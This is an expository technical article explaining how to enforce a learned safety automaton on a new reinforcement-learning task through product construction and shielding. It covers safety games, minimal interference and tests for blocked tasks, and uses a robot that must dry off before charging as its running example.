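# Enforcing a learned safety automaton on a new task with product construction and shielding

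## Applying a learned safety rule to a task it was not learned on

Shielding is a technique for keeping an agent that learns by trial and error within a safety rule. A separate component, the shield, sits between the agent and its environment and blocks or replaces any action after which it could no longer guarantee that the agent will follow the rule. An engineer can write the rule by hand, or an algorithm can learn it from people who demonstrate a task or judge examples of behaviour. The learned rule can take the form of a finite automaton, a small state machine that reads facts about each situation the agent enters and moves to a "violated" state once the agent has broken the rule.

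Reusing the automaton on a new task with its own map, goal and dynamics avoids collecting the feedback again, but it requires a model of the new environment. The designer combines the automaton with this model, computes which actions keep the rule satisfiable there, and blocks the others while the agent runs. Under the right conditions, this guarantees that the agent will not break the rule, but not that it will finish its task. The method fails mainly when the agent stays safe but makes no progress.

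### A robot that must dry off before charging

Suppose a robot has been taught the rule that if it enters water, it must visit a dryer before it goes to the charger. The rule is adapted from *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021). The robot gets a new map with five cells: a start S, water W, a junction J, a dryer D and a charger C. Links join S to W, W to J, J to D and J to C. At each step the robot moves along a link, in either direction, or stays put. Its task is to reach C. The quickest route, S–W–J–C, takes three moves and breaks the rule. The quickest route that follows the rule goes through the dryer, S–W–J–D–J–C, and takes five moves.

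The standard mathematical description of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. In the example, the states are the five cells, every move succeeds with probability 1, and the reward could be 1 for arriving at C. A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected total reward, usually multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, below 1, for every step of delay.

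Rules are written in terms of propositions, which are statements that are either true or false in a given state. The robot's rule uses the propositions water, dryer and charger. The labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true there. Here L(W) = {water}, L(D) = {dryer} and L(C) = {charger}, while L(S) and L(J) are empty.

The rule is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has a finite set of states Q, a starting state q₀, an alphabet of inputs, a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and input, and a set F of accepting states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use such a DFA as a safety automaton, in which F contains the safe states and a run satisfies the rule if it visits only those states. The robot's automaton starts in "dry" and reads the label of each cell the robot enters.

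| Current state | Empty label | {water} | {dryer} | {charger} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | dry | wet | dry | dry |
| wet | wet | wet | dry | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

On the three-move route, the automaton goes from dry to wet at W, stays wet at J, and enters the "violated" state at C. On the five-move route, it returns to dry at D, so the later visit to C does not violate the rule.

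The automaton can move to another map because its table doesn't refer to any cell of this one. But three propositions allow eight labels, and the table covers only the four that occur here. If another building had a dryer and a charger in the same cell, the automaton would need an entry for {dryer, charger}. Feedback from places without such a cell gives little evidence for what that entry should be.

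### Safety and liveness

The robot's situation contains two requirements of different kinds. "Never charge while wet" forbids something. "Reach the charger" asks for something to happen, at no particular time. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the distinction the form that computer scientists still use. They treat a property as a set P of infinite sequences of states, namely the acceptable ones. (A run that terminates counts as infinite by repeating its last state.)

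P is a safety property if every unacceptable sequence goes wrong at an identifiable step, after which no continuation can repair it. In symbols, where σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

P is a liveness property if no finite beginning is ever beyond repair:

for every finite sequence α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

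The wet-robot rule is a safety property, because no later move can undo a violation once the robot has stepped into C. Reaching C is a liveness property, because however long the robot has taken, it could still arrive later. A safety property can involve memory and time. For example, one rule in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper requires a valve, once opened, to stay open for at least three seconds. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. No finite sequence of moves violates "reach C eventually", but a robot that has not reached C after ten moves has violated "reach C within ten moves".

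Many requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In their proof, P̄ is the smallest safety property that contains a given property P, and M contains every sequence except those in P̄ but not in P. The intersection of P̄ and M is therefore P. M is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in M. If one did not, all its continuations would be in P̄ but not in P, and removing them from P̄ would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the definition of P̄.

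*Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) gives a mechanical procedure for splitting a deterministic Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences and accepts those that bring it to an accepting state infinitely often. To get the safety half, one deletes every state from which no accepting state is reachable and marks the remaining states as accepting. This helps when the automaton is learned from demonstrations, because people who demonstrate a task show its goal and its restrictions together. For example, an automaton for "eventually charge, and never while wet" has a violated state from which it cannot reach an accepting state. Deleting that state and marking the others as accepting leaves only the prohibition, which can then be applied to a task with a different goal.

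Liveness in this sense is defined over sequences, whether or not any map permits them. If the dryer is removed from the map, the wet robot can no longer visit a dryer and then the charger, but that sequence still satisfies the definition. The robot can stay put or move between S, W and J forever without breaking the rule, but it will never charge. The task is blocked, meaning that the robot always has a permitted action but no permitted behaviour completes the task. A deadlock is worse in one respect, because the shield then permits no action at all.

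### What "zero-shot" can mean

Researchers use "zero-shot" for claims of different strength. The weakest is that a rule can be reused on a new task without being relearned. Cho, Jang and Park (2025) reuse a rule in this way in *ILCL*, a method that infers temporal rules from demonstrations. In simulation, ILCL learned a rule about keeping a peg in contact with a hole during insertion, which they then applied to a real robot arm and holes tilted at new angles. The rule needed no new demonstrations, but the policy needed 4 hours of training for each experiment, within 10,000 steps of real-world interaction. ILCL penalises violations during training and does not use a shield to enforce the rule.

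A stronger claim is that one can compute a shield for the new task from the automaton, the new labels and a model of the new dynamics, without asking people more about the rule. The agent may still have to learn how to do the task, which it does with the shield in place.

Other papers mean that the task policy needs no further training. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) trains an agent that can follow requirements it has never encountered, written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for rules about order in time with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), a robot learns motor behaviours from recorded demonstrations, and an automaton built from an LTL formula combines them at deployment in orders that the demonstrations did not contain. Both papers apply existing skills to new instructions. Applying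 a learned safety rule to a new task is nearly the reverse, because it uses an existing rule in a new environment, so success at one is weak evidence about the other. *One Subgoal at a Time* also reports a limit that matters for both, which is that zero-shot adaptation remains an open problem when the agent observes a new proposition through a kind of signal that was absent from training, such as its own speed or heading.

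Zero-shot enforcement is the useful notion for safety. It means applying the learned rule to a new task without new feedback about the rule, even if the task policy needs training.

### What each new task has to supply

The labelling function connects the automaton to the new environment. A person can label the five-cell map by hand in a minute, but a robot with a camera needs a classifier to recognise water, and the shield relies on the classifier's labels even when they are wrong. Könighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

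The other input is a model of the dynamics, which the shield needs to plan ahead. By the time a violation is one step away, it may be too late to prevent it. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, and how long before depends on how it brakes.

The model can be much cruder than the real environment. Alshiekh and colleagues require a finite abstraction that is conservative, meaning that every course of events possible in the environment must also be possible in the model. An absolute guarantee depends only on what can happen after each action, not on the probabilities. Könighofer and colleagues add that the model can leave out features irrelevant to safety, such as temperature and the position of the goal. Leaving out the goal keeps the computation small and lets one shield serve many goals on the same map, but the computation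 then doesn't check whether the agent can still reach the goal.

The moves a shield must forbid depend on the dynamics as well as the rule. Suppose the floor at J is slippery, so that a robot heading for D sometimes slides into C. The automaton and the labels stay the same, but a wet robot at J can no longer head for the dryer without risking a violation. A shield that guarantees the rule must therefore forbid the move, which keeps the robot safe but leaves the task blocked. If the model omitted the slide, the shield would permit the move and the robot would sometimes charge while wet.

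### Why a rule over propositions travels better than a penalty

A more familiar way to discourage bad behaviour is to attach a penalty to bad states and let the agent maximise its reward. A penalty on a particular cell loses its meaning when the map changes. It also can't capture the rule for C, which is acceptable when the robot is dry and forbidden when it is wet. Penalising C discourages dry visits as well as wet ones, and leaving it unpenalised allows both. The reward needs to depend on whether the robot is wet, which the automaton's state records.

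The right size of a penalty depends on the dynamics even where no such memory of water is involved. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. An agent that wants to reach a goal without ever touching a bad state must choose between two actions. Action a₁ passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal for certain. Action a₂ reaches the goal cleanly with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it enters a different bad state and stays there forever. Since a₁ always touches a bad state, a₂ is the better choice whenever p is below 1. Suppose the goal is worth 1, each step in a bad state carries a penalty of r, and the discount factor is 0.8. With p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the agent choose a₂, but with p = 0.3, no value of r does.

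The algebra shows why. Getting stuck costs r in every later step, which with discounting adds up to γr/(1 − γ), against a single γr for passing through. Action a₂ therefore earns more exactly when

r · (1 − p/(1 − γ)) > γp.

With γ = 0.8, the bracket reaches zero at p = 0.2. Beyond that point, a larger penalty only makes a₂ look worse. The designer wanted to minimise the chance of touching a bad state, but the reward counts how often the agent is in one. Under a formula such as "avoid bad states until the goal", a₂ is preferred at every slip probability below 1, because the first contact counts as failure and later contacts make no difference. Littman and colleagues note that a reward can do the same if the state includes one extra bit recording whether the agent has touched a bad state. The benefit comes from this memory, which a penalty attached to the automaton's "violated" state would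 also have.

The same brittleness appears in learned rewards. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, to learn a reward for recharging without touching lava in a grid world. The reward depended on a tile's colour and not its position, so it applied to other maps without adjustment. On the original map, it led the agent safely to a charger. After the researchers removed one charging tile and changed nothing else, the path with the highest discounted reward went through lava.

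*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the opposing argument that reward functions transfer well. Its example is a change in transition noise, which can make an observed policy useless while the reward function still applies. This seems right when the alternative is copying a policy. But it assumes that the learned reward is close enough to the true one in the ways that matter on the new task, and demonstrations cannot guarantee this. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, within its framework, none of the standard models of a demonstrator's behaviour can guarantee that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward once the transition function or the discount factor changes. A change in the starting state is harmless, but the new tasks of interest here mostly change the transitions.

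Littman and colleagues also describe a weakness of temporal rules. Suppose the rule is "stay in the good state for ever", and two actions keep the agent there with probabilities p₁ and p₂ per step. If p₁ is exactly 1 and p₂ is very slightly less, the first action satisfies the rule with certainty and the second will almost surely violate it eventually. No finite number of trials can reliably distinguish the two. The rule means the same thing in a new environment, but an arbitrarily small error in the model can change which actions are judged to satisfy it. Their remedy, geometric LTL, lets each temporal operator expire with a small probability at every step, so that small errors in the model have only a bounded effect.

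### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on this method comes from proofs, simulations, a few trials with physical robots and tests on software agents. A proof covers every run, including runs nobody would think to test, provided that the model and the labels are correct, which has to be checked empirically.

Simulations can show how much a shield helps or hinders learning. In one demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a simulated drone delivers packages while a second drone tries to collide with it. The shielded agent never violated the safety rule and, averaged over five runs, learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. But the theory predicts no violations when the shield's model fits the simulated world, so such results are much better evidence about learning speed than about safety outside the simulator.

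Robot trials test a method with real sensors and friction, but they are usually few. Cho and colleagues describe their real-world insertions, into holes at −25°, 60° and 90°, as a qualitative study and report no failure rate. Success in these trials makes transfer to hardware credible but does not show how often it would fail. Tests on software agents, including language models that use tools, can cover many more cases. Because the labels in these tests describe things like messages and tool calls, the tests help show whether the approach extends beyond maps and motion, but they provide little evidence about whether a robot's model of a slippery floor is accurate.

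## Proofs about the product construction and the actions it permits

The map tracks the robot's position, and the safety automaton tracks whether it is wet. The product construction pairs the two, so each state contains all the information the shield needs. A search over these pairs then finds the actions after which the agent can still guarantee that it won't break the rule.

### Pairing the environment with the automaton

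Let the environment have a set of states X, a starting state x₀, a set of actions A, and transition probabilities P(x′ | x, a). The automaton's Q, q₀ and δ and the labelling function L are as before. The states of the product are all pairs (x, q). The product starts in (x₀, δ(q₀, L(x₀))), because the automaton begins by reading the label of the starting state. An action a leads from (x, q) to (x′, q′) with probability

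P(x′ | x, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(x′)), and 0 otherwise.

After each environment transition, the automaton updates on the label of the state the agent has just entered. For example, when a wet robot moves from J to D, the product goes from (J, wet) to (D, dry).

*RECREG* (2026), a paper on shields that hand control to a recovery policy, uses this definition and shows that adding the automaton doesn't change the environment's behaviour. Since δ gives exactly one next state, each path through the environment corresponds to exactly one path through the product, with the same probability. The probability that a policy breaks the rule therefore equals the probability that it reaches a violated state in the product, so a rule about the agent's history can be treated as a set of states to avoid.

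### Turning a learned automaton into a safety automaton

In a safety automaton, a state is accepting if no violation has occurred so far. An automaton learned from demonstrations may instead accept only complete, successful runs, so its accepting states mark where the agent may stop, and a non-accepting state need not be a violation. For example, if every demonstration ended at the charger, the starting state would not be accepting, and a designer who treated all non-accepting states as violations would count the robot as in violation before its first move.

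The correct conversion applies Alpern and Schneider's split to finite sequences. The designer finds every state from which no sequence of labels leads to acceptance, merges these states into one absorbing "violated" state, and marks all the others as safe.

The conversion discards any liveness requirement in the rule. This does no harm when the new task has its own goal, but it matters when the requirement was the point of the rule. Suppose people meant to teach "a robot that gets wet must eventually dry off", with no mention of the charger. A wet robot could always visit a dryer later, so acceptance remains reachable from every state. No state becomes "violated", and the resulting shield blocks nothing. A deadline, such as drying off within ten moves, would survive the conversion, but someone has to choose the number of moves.

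The construction also needs a rule for missing transitions. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields as components attached to hardware designs. In its hand-written automata, a missing transition leads to the error state because the designer left it out on purpose. In a learned automaton, a transition may be missing only because nobody demonstrated that label. The shield will block every unfamiliar situation if missing transitions lead to "violated", and will ignore such situations if those transitions return to the current state.

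### The safety game

The shield must block an action if it could lead to a state from which the agent can no longer prevent a violation. Solving a game identifies these actions. In each product state, the agent picks an action, and an opponent then picks any next state that has a positive probability. The agent wins if the play never reaches a violated state. A slide that happens once in a million moves therefore counts as much as one that happens every other move.

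Write Post(x, q, a) for the set of product states to which action a can lead from (x, q). The algorithm works as follows:

1. Let Win₀ contain every product state whose automaton part is not "violated".
2. From Winᵢ, keep each state that has at least one action a with Post(x, q, a) ⊆ Winᵢ. Call the result Winᵢ₊₁.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing. The remaining set is the winning region, Win.

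The procedure ends because each pass except the last removes at least one state from a finite set. It also never removes a state from any set Y of safe states in which the agent always has an action that cannot lead out of Y. Every such Y lies inside Win₀. If Y lies inside Winᵢ, the same actions keep the agent inside Winᵢ, so the next pass keeps all of Y. Win therefore contains every such Y and is the largest of them, which is why the procedure is called a greatest-fixpoint computation.

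A safe state can still lie outside the winning region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a set of lecture slides by Alechina and Logan, gives a small example in which states 0 and 1 are safe and state 2 is not. In state 1, the opponent can answer either of the agent's actions with a move to state 2, so the first pass removes state 1. In state 0, the agent can stay where it is. The winning region is therefore {0}, and staying is the only permitted action.

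Once the algorithm has found Win, one more pass over its states collects the permitted actions:

Perm(x, q) = {a : Post(x, q, a) ⊆ Win}.

Every state in Win has at least one permitted action, since otherwise step 2 would have removed it.

When the dynamics are uncertain, this computation can find safety limits that the rule does not state, as in a hot-water tank example described by Alshiekh and colleagues. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres. In three seconds the inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flowed out, so opening at 94 could fill the tank. The shield also opens the valve when the level gets too low and keeps it open until the tank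 holds 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds and 3 litres could drain in that time.

### The robot's fifteen states

With five cells and three automaton states, the robot's product has 15 states, five of them violated and ten safe. The robot can reach seven of the safe states. It can't reach (W, dry), because entering water makes it wet; (D, wet), because the dryer dries it; or (C, wet), because a wet robot that enters C goes straight to "violated".

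| Product state | Permitted actions | Blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| (S, dry) | stay, go to W | none |
| (S, wet) | stay, go to W | none |
| (W, wet) | stay, go to S, go to J | none |
| (J, wet) | stay, go to W, go to D | go to C |
| (J, dry) | stay, go to W, go to D, go to C | none |
| (D, dry) | stay, go to J | none |
| (C, dry) | stay, go to J | none |

Each of the ten safe states has an action that keeps the robot safe, so the first pass removes nothing and the algorithm stops. Of the 19 actions available in the seven reachable states, the shield blocks only the move from J to C while the robot is wet. The shortest permitted route to the charger is

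(S, dry) → (W, wet) → (J, wet) → (D, dry) → (J, dry) → (C, dry),

which takes five moves, against three without the rule.

On this map, a much simpler shield would work as well: a one-step check that blocks any action leading directly to "violated". This check fails if the move from J to C is replaced with a tunnel T, which has an empty label and takes the robot to C on the next step, whatever the robot does. The product now has 18 states, 12 of them safe. The one-step check allows a wet robot to enter the tunnel because (T, wet) is not a violated state. From there every action leads to (C, violated), so no safe action remains.

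The fixpoint algorithm removes (T, wet) in its first pass, since all of its actions lead to a violation. The second pass keeps (J, wet), because the robot can still stay put or move to W or D. The algorithm removes no other states and stops with 11. At (J, wet), the shield blocks the entrance to the tunnel, but a dry robot may still go through. The shortest permitted route takes six moves, compared with four without the rule.

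Looking two steps ahead would be enough for this tunnel but not for a longer one. If the tunnel has n cells, a check that looks k steps ahead lets the wet robot in whenever n is at least k. The fixpoint algorithm doesn't depend on a fixed lookahead, because it works back from the far end and removes one wet tunnel cell per pass. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) uses a similar chain of states to explain why agents find it hard to learn from accidents. The mistake is the action that enters the chain, although the transition into the last state appears to be the mistake.

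One-step checks are nevertheless common. *Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) describes the typical shield as permitting an action when the next state is in a user-defined set of safe states. Such a shield is sound if that set is the winning region, or any other set that the agent can always stay inside. If the set instead contains all the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, the shield will let the robot enter the tunnel.

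### Masking before the choice and correcting after it

A shield can apply the permitted-action set at two points. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield gives the agent an action mask, and the agent chooses from the actions the mask allows. In post-posed shielding, the agent proposes an action and the shield replaces it if it is not permitted.

With a mask, the agent's policy π becomes

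π′(a | x, q) = π(a | x, q) / Z if a ∈ Perm(x, q), and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability that π gives to the permitted actions. Suppose that at (J, wet) a half-trained policy gives 0.7 to C, 0.2 to D, and 0.05 each to W and staying put. The mask removes C, which leaves Z = 0.3. The robot then goes to D with probability 2/3 and chooses each of the other two with probability 1/6. The agent's relative preferences among the permitted actions stay the same. Shperberg and colleagues add a default policy for states in which the shield permits nothing, but an agent that starts in the winning region and obeys the mask never needs it.

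Post-posed shielding works with an agent that has already finished training and cannot accept a mask. The agent needs no information about the shield. But the shield has to choose a replacement for each action it blocks, and in Alshiekh and colleagues' construction this can be any fixed permitted action. The choice can determine whether the robot reaches its goal. Suppose a robot's fixed policy heads straight for the charger on the original map. At J it proposes C, and the shield blocks this because the robot is wet. If the replacement is "stay", the robot proposes C again on the next step and remains at J forever, although a permitted route exists. If the replacement is "go to D", the robot dries off, returns to J and charges.

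Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first permitted one. A robot at J that ranks C first and D second will go to C when dry and to D when wet, because the shield blocks C when the robot is wet. The robot therefore succeeds without observing the automaton's state.

If the agent is still learning, the designer must also decide how it learns from an action that the shield replaced. The agent can record a penalty for the action it proposed, or credit that action with the reward that the replacement earned. Crediting the action may well leave unsafe proposals in the final policy, which is harmless as long as the shield replaces them. Penalties discourage unsafe proposals but don't guarantee that they disappear, so the shield has to stay in place after training with either method.

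Alshiekh and colleagues compared these options in a 15-by-9 grid world where a robot had to avoid walls and a moving opponent. Only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties for corrected ones found the optimal path; the others settled on worse routes. In a 9-by-9 world, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward, while a shielded agent with ranked actions did. Both environments are small and have exact models, so the results are better evidence about how to connect a shield to a learner than about how much a shield would help elsewhere.

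Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield and the environment together form an ordinary MDP, so any learning algorithm that converges on MDPs still converges under a shield, provided that the agent observes the shield's state as well as the environment's. With post-correction, the way the shield picks replacement actions must also stay the same over time. A robot that sees only "J" would average its experience of J when wet and when dry. This wouldn't affect safety, but it might keep the robot from learning the best route.

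Post-correction, the older arrangement, was designed by Bloem and colleagues for circuits too complex to verify, such as a traffic-light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. One of their rules requires both lights to be red between green on one road and green on the other. If the controller requests green on both roads, the shield must output something else and then determine which permitted output the controller was meant to produce. Their shield tracks every possibility at once, so in the worst case its construction time grows exponentially with the number of states in the rules' automaton. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield avoids this exponential growth because its automaton tracks the action the agent actually executed.

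### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose that the starting product state lies in the winning region, that the model includes everything that can happen in the real environment, and that the labels are correct. Then two things follow:

- If the agent takes only permitted actions, no run violates the rule, and the agent always has at least one permitted action.
- Any other shield that guarantees the rule from the same model must block every action that this one blocks.

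The first part follows by induction. The agent starts in Win, every permitted action leads only to states in Win, and every state in Win is safe and has a permitted action. The agent therefore never violates the rule or deadlocks. The proof does not depend on the goal, so it holds even on a map where the rule makes the task impossible.

For the second part, suppose the shield blocks action a. Then a can lead to a state outside Win, from which the opponent can force a violation in a finite number of steps. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment in which everything the model allows has positive probability. This environment is consistent with everything the shield has observed, and taking a there leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. Since the shield cannot distinguish this environment from the real one, it has to block a.

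"Minimal interference" is therefore relative to the model. If the model includes a slippery floor at J but the real floor is dry, the shield stops a wet robot from going to the dryer. An engineer with a more accurate model could safely permit the move, but no shield could do so using the original model.

For safety rules, the least restrictive shield is unique and needs only the current product state. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) credits both results to Thomas (1995). It also proves that a correct, minimally interfering shield never changes the actions of an agent that would have followed the rule anyway. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) proves a matching result for games whose states are windows of recent history, showing that the computed action sets include every action that any winning strategy could use.

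For other kinds of requirement, a least-interfering shield may not be unique or even exist. *Towards Responsible AI* notes that some specifications have no such shield even though some agents satisfy them. For example, to enforce the liveness requirement "reach C eventually", a shield could let the robot wander for 100 moves before steering it to C. Any longer finite limit would be less restrictive, but letting the robot wander forever would break the requirement. When the rule instead limits the probability of a violation, several maximal shields can exist because, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows, shields can distribute the same permitted risk differently across states.

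### The conditions behind it

If the robot starts in a state outside the winning region, such as wet and already inside the tunnel, no choice of actions can guarantee that it follows the rule. A designer can check for this before the robot moves by testing whether the starting state is in Win.

The model can be imprecise as long as it includes every transition that can occur. For instance, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) forms the product with a learned set of possible transition functions, and its guarantee holds if the set contains the true function.

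If something happens that the model excludes, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield moves to a "paradise state", which counts as a win for the agent, and permits every action from then on. Alechina and Logan call this choice debatable. It makes sense when computing the winning region, because an opponent that could make impossible moves would win from almost anywhere. But a running robot has reason to be more cautious after an observation the model excludes, so the choice makes much less sense there. A designer could keep the definition for the computation and add a separate emergency response, such as stopping, for when the model fails, though the theorem wouldn't cover that response.

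The shield also needs the current state when it acts. *Towards Responsible AI* describes games in which the agent sees each state a fixed number of steps late. Such a game is equivalent to one without delay in which each state also includes the same number of the agent's most recent actions. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state that the agent might now occupy. In one example with a one-step delay, action b may be unsafe if the agent has just done a, and a may be unsafe if it has just done b. The agent can always choose safely if it remembers its last action, but otherwise it has no winning strategy.

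### Size and cost

The product has |X| · |Q| states. Bloem and colleagues cite a standard result that solving a safety game takes time proportional to its number of states plus its number of transitions. To reach that speed, the solver must work backwards from each removed state, because scanning the whole product on every pass can take much longer. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield from the 602-state water-tank game in less than a second. Their shields took 0.6 seconds for the 15-by-9 grid world and 2 seconds for the 9-by-9 one.

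Politowicz and colleagues object that this kind of computation grows exponentially and limits the method's use. The computation takes time linear in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states, before counting the automaton's states.

According to Alechina and Logan, translating a rule from the safety fragment of linear temporal logic can produce an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Learning the rule directly as an automaton avoids this translation, and the automaton's size is known before anyone builds a shield.

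Enforcing several rules together multiplies the sizes of their automata. The combined automaton runs them side by side and enters "violated" as soon as any one of them does. Ten rules with two safe states each have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 safe combinations, so a map of 10,000 cells could give about 10 million safe product states.

Computing a separate shield for each rule, instead of one shield for the combined product, and permitting only the actions that all of them permit can leave the robot with no action, even when each shield is correct. Suppose one rule requires the robot to reach the dryer within two moves of first getting wet, and another forbids it to enter J while wet. On the original map, each shield alone lets the robot step from S into the water. The first permits the step because the robot can go on through J to D, and the second because the robot can stay at W or turn back. Once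 the robot is at W, the first shield permits only the move to J and the second permits every action except that one, so no action remains. The fixpoint algorithm on the combined product would have blocked the step into the water.

### Wrong inputs, valid proofs

The proof does not show that the rule, the labels or the model is correct. If any one of them is wrong, a wet robot on the five-cell map can reach the charger even though the proof is valid.

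Suppose the learned automaton mistakenly returns from "wet" to "dry" on an empty label, as if leaving the water dried the robot. The shield then treats the robot as dry at J and permits S–W–J–C. The same happens if the automaton is right but the camera fails to recognise the water at W, because the automaton never leaves "dry". If the model omits the slippery floor at J, the robot can slide into the charger on its way to the dryer.

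The slide can be detected because the robot ends up somewhere the model excluded, but by then it is already in the charger. The faulty automaton and the missed water can't be detected this way, because every observation agrees with the model and the shield's log shows no violations. Finding these errors requires comparing the automaton with new human judgements about what the rule permits, and the classifier's labels with scenes whose contents are already known.

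## Proofs about safety, progress and tasks that the rule makes impossible

Even with the right rule, the right labels and an accurate model, a shield can still keep the robot from ever charging. The winning region includes every state from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whether or not it can also reach the charger. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a robot can typically stay safe by remaining at rest indefinitely.

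If even a maximally permissive shield allows no behaviour that reaches the charger, no other correct shield allows one either. The designer then has to change the rule, the labels, the model, the map or the goal.

The robot can also fail to make progress by taking a permitted action that makes an initially achievable task impossible. A search of the product can detect this problem, as well as deadlocks and blocked tasks, before the robot moves.

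### The map without a dryer

Removing the dryer from the five-cell map leaves S, W, J and C in a line. The product then has 12 states, and the eight safe ones are all in the winning region. From (S, dry), the robot can reach only four of these eight: (S, dry), (W, wet), (J, wet) and (S, wet). The map no longer has anything that can dry the robot after it enters the water.

The robot has ten actions in total across these four states, and the shield blocks only one, the move from J to C. "Stay" is always permitted, so the robot never deadlocks. The shield is very permissive when measured by the number of actions it blocks, but the move from J to C is the only way to reach the charger.

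Searching backwards from the charger also shows that the robot cannot reach it. The safe states at C are (C, dry) and (C, wet), and permitted moves lead to either of them from only two other states, (J, dry) and (W, dry). The robot starts in one of the other four of the eight safe states, and no permitted move leads from those four to the group that contains the charger.

### Testing whether the task is achievable

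To run this test on any map, the designer first puts back the goal, which the safety model may have left out. If the goal is a place, the goal set G contains every state of the winning region at that place. A task with stages, such as "fetch a parcel, then charge", needs a second automaton that records progress, and each product state then includes that automaton's state as well. The search works backwards from G without leaving the winning region, Win:

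1. Let R₀ = G.
2. Add to Rᵢ every state in Win that has a permitted action a for which Post(x, q, a) contains at least one state of Rᵢ. Call the result Rᵢ₊₁.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass adds nothing. Call the final set R.

The task is blocked if the starting state is outside R. Otherwise, some run succeeds, although that run may depend on luck.

This test is enough when every move has exactly one possible result. Otherwise, the designer has to choose how strong a guarantee to require. The strongest is that the agent succeeds whatever the environment does. To test for it, the designer changes step 2 so that every state in Post(x, q, a) must already be in Rᵢ. From any state that enters the set on pass i, the agent can then guarantee reaching the goal within i moves. On the original map, with the dryer in place, the starting state enters on the fifth pass, which matches the five-move route.

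Between these two lies success with probability one. The test for it treats a run as finished when it reaches G, and repeats the search inside a shrinking set:

1. Let Y = Win.
2. Find every state in Y from which the agent can reach G with positive probability, using only actions that cannot lead out of Y.
3. Remove all other states from Y. Repeat from step 2 until nothing more disappears.

To see why this works, suppose n states remain. From each of them, the agent has a plan that reaches the goal within n moves with probability at least p > 0. If an attempt fails, the agent is still in Y and can try again. The chance that m attempts in a row fail is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as m grows.

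A faulty dryer door shows how the three answers come apart:

| Dryer on the original map | Some run succeeds | Probability one | Whatever the environment does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door always opens | yes | yes | yes |
| Door jams on one try in ten, and the robot can try again | yes | yes | no |
| First try locks the door for good with probability 0.1 | yes | no | no |
| No dryer | no | no | no |

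In the second row, an opponent could jam the door every time, but a door that jams at random almost surely won't jam every time. In the third, the first pass removes every state in which the robot is wet and the door is locked. Trying the door can lead to one of those states, so the next pass excludes that action and removes the starting state too. The robot's best chance of success is 0.9.

Researchers often combine a strict safety requirement with a weaker progress requirement. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) requires the agent to reach unsafe states with probability zero and the goal with probability one. This seems a sensible default, because if progress had to be guaranteed against every opponent, many ordinary tasks would count as impossible. A door that jams one time in ten would be treated like a door that never opens,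 since an opponent could make it jam every time.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish, because a shield can keep the goal within reach but can't make the agent go there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) therefore assumes that the policy is fair, meaning that in any state it visits infinitely often, it also takes every allowed action infinitely often. With a shield that prevents dead ends, a fair policy eventually reaches the goal. A learner that keeps a small chance of trying every allowed action is fair, but a trained policy that always picks its top-ranked action may not be. For example, if that action at S is to stay, the agent will never charge.

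### Deadlocks and lost tasks

The fixpoint shield cannot deadlock an agent that starts in the winning region, so a deadlock points to a starting state outside that region, an event outside the model, or a shield built in another way. The designer can check for deadlocks by listing the states that the agent can reach under the shield and looking for one with no permitted action.

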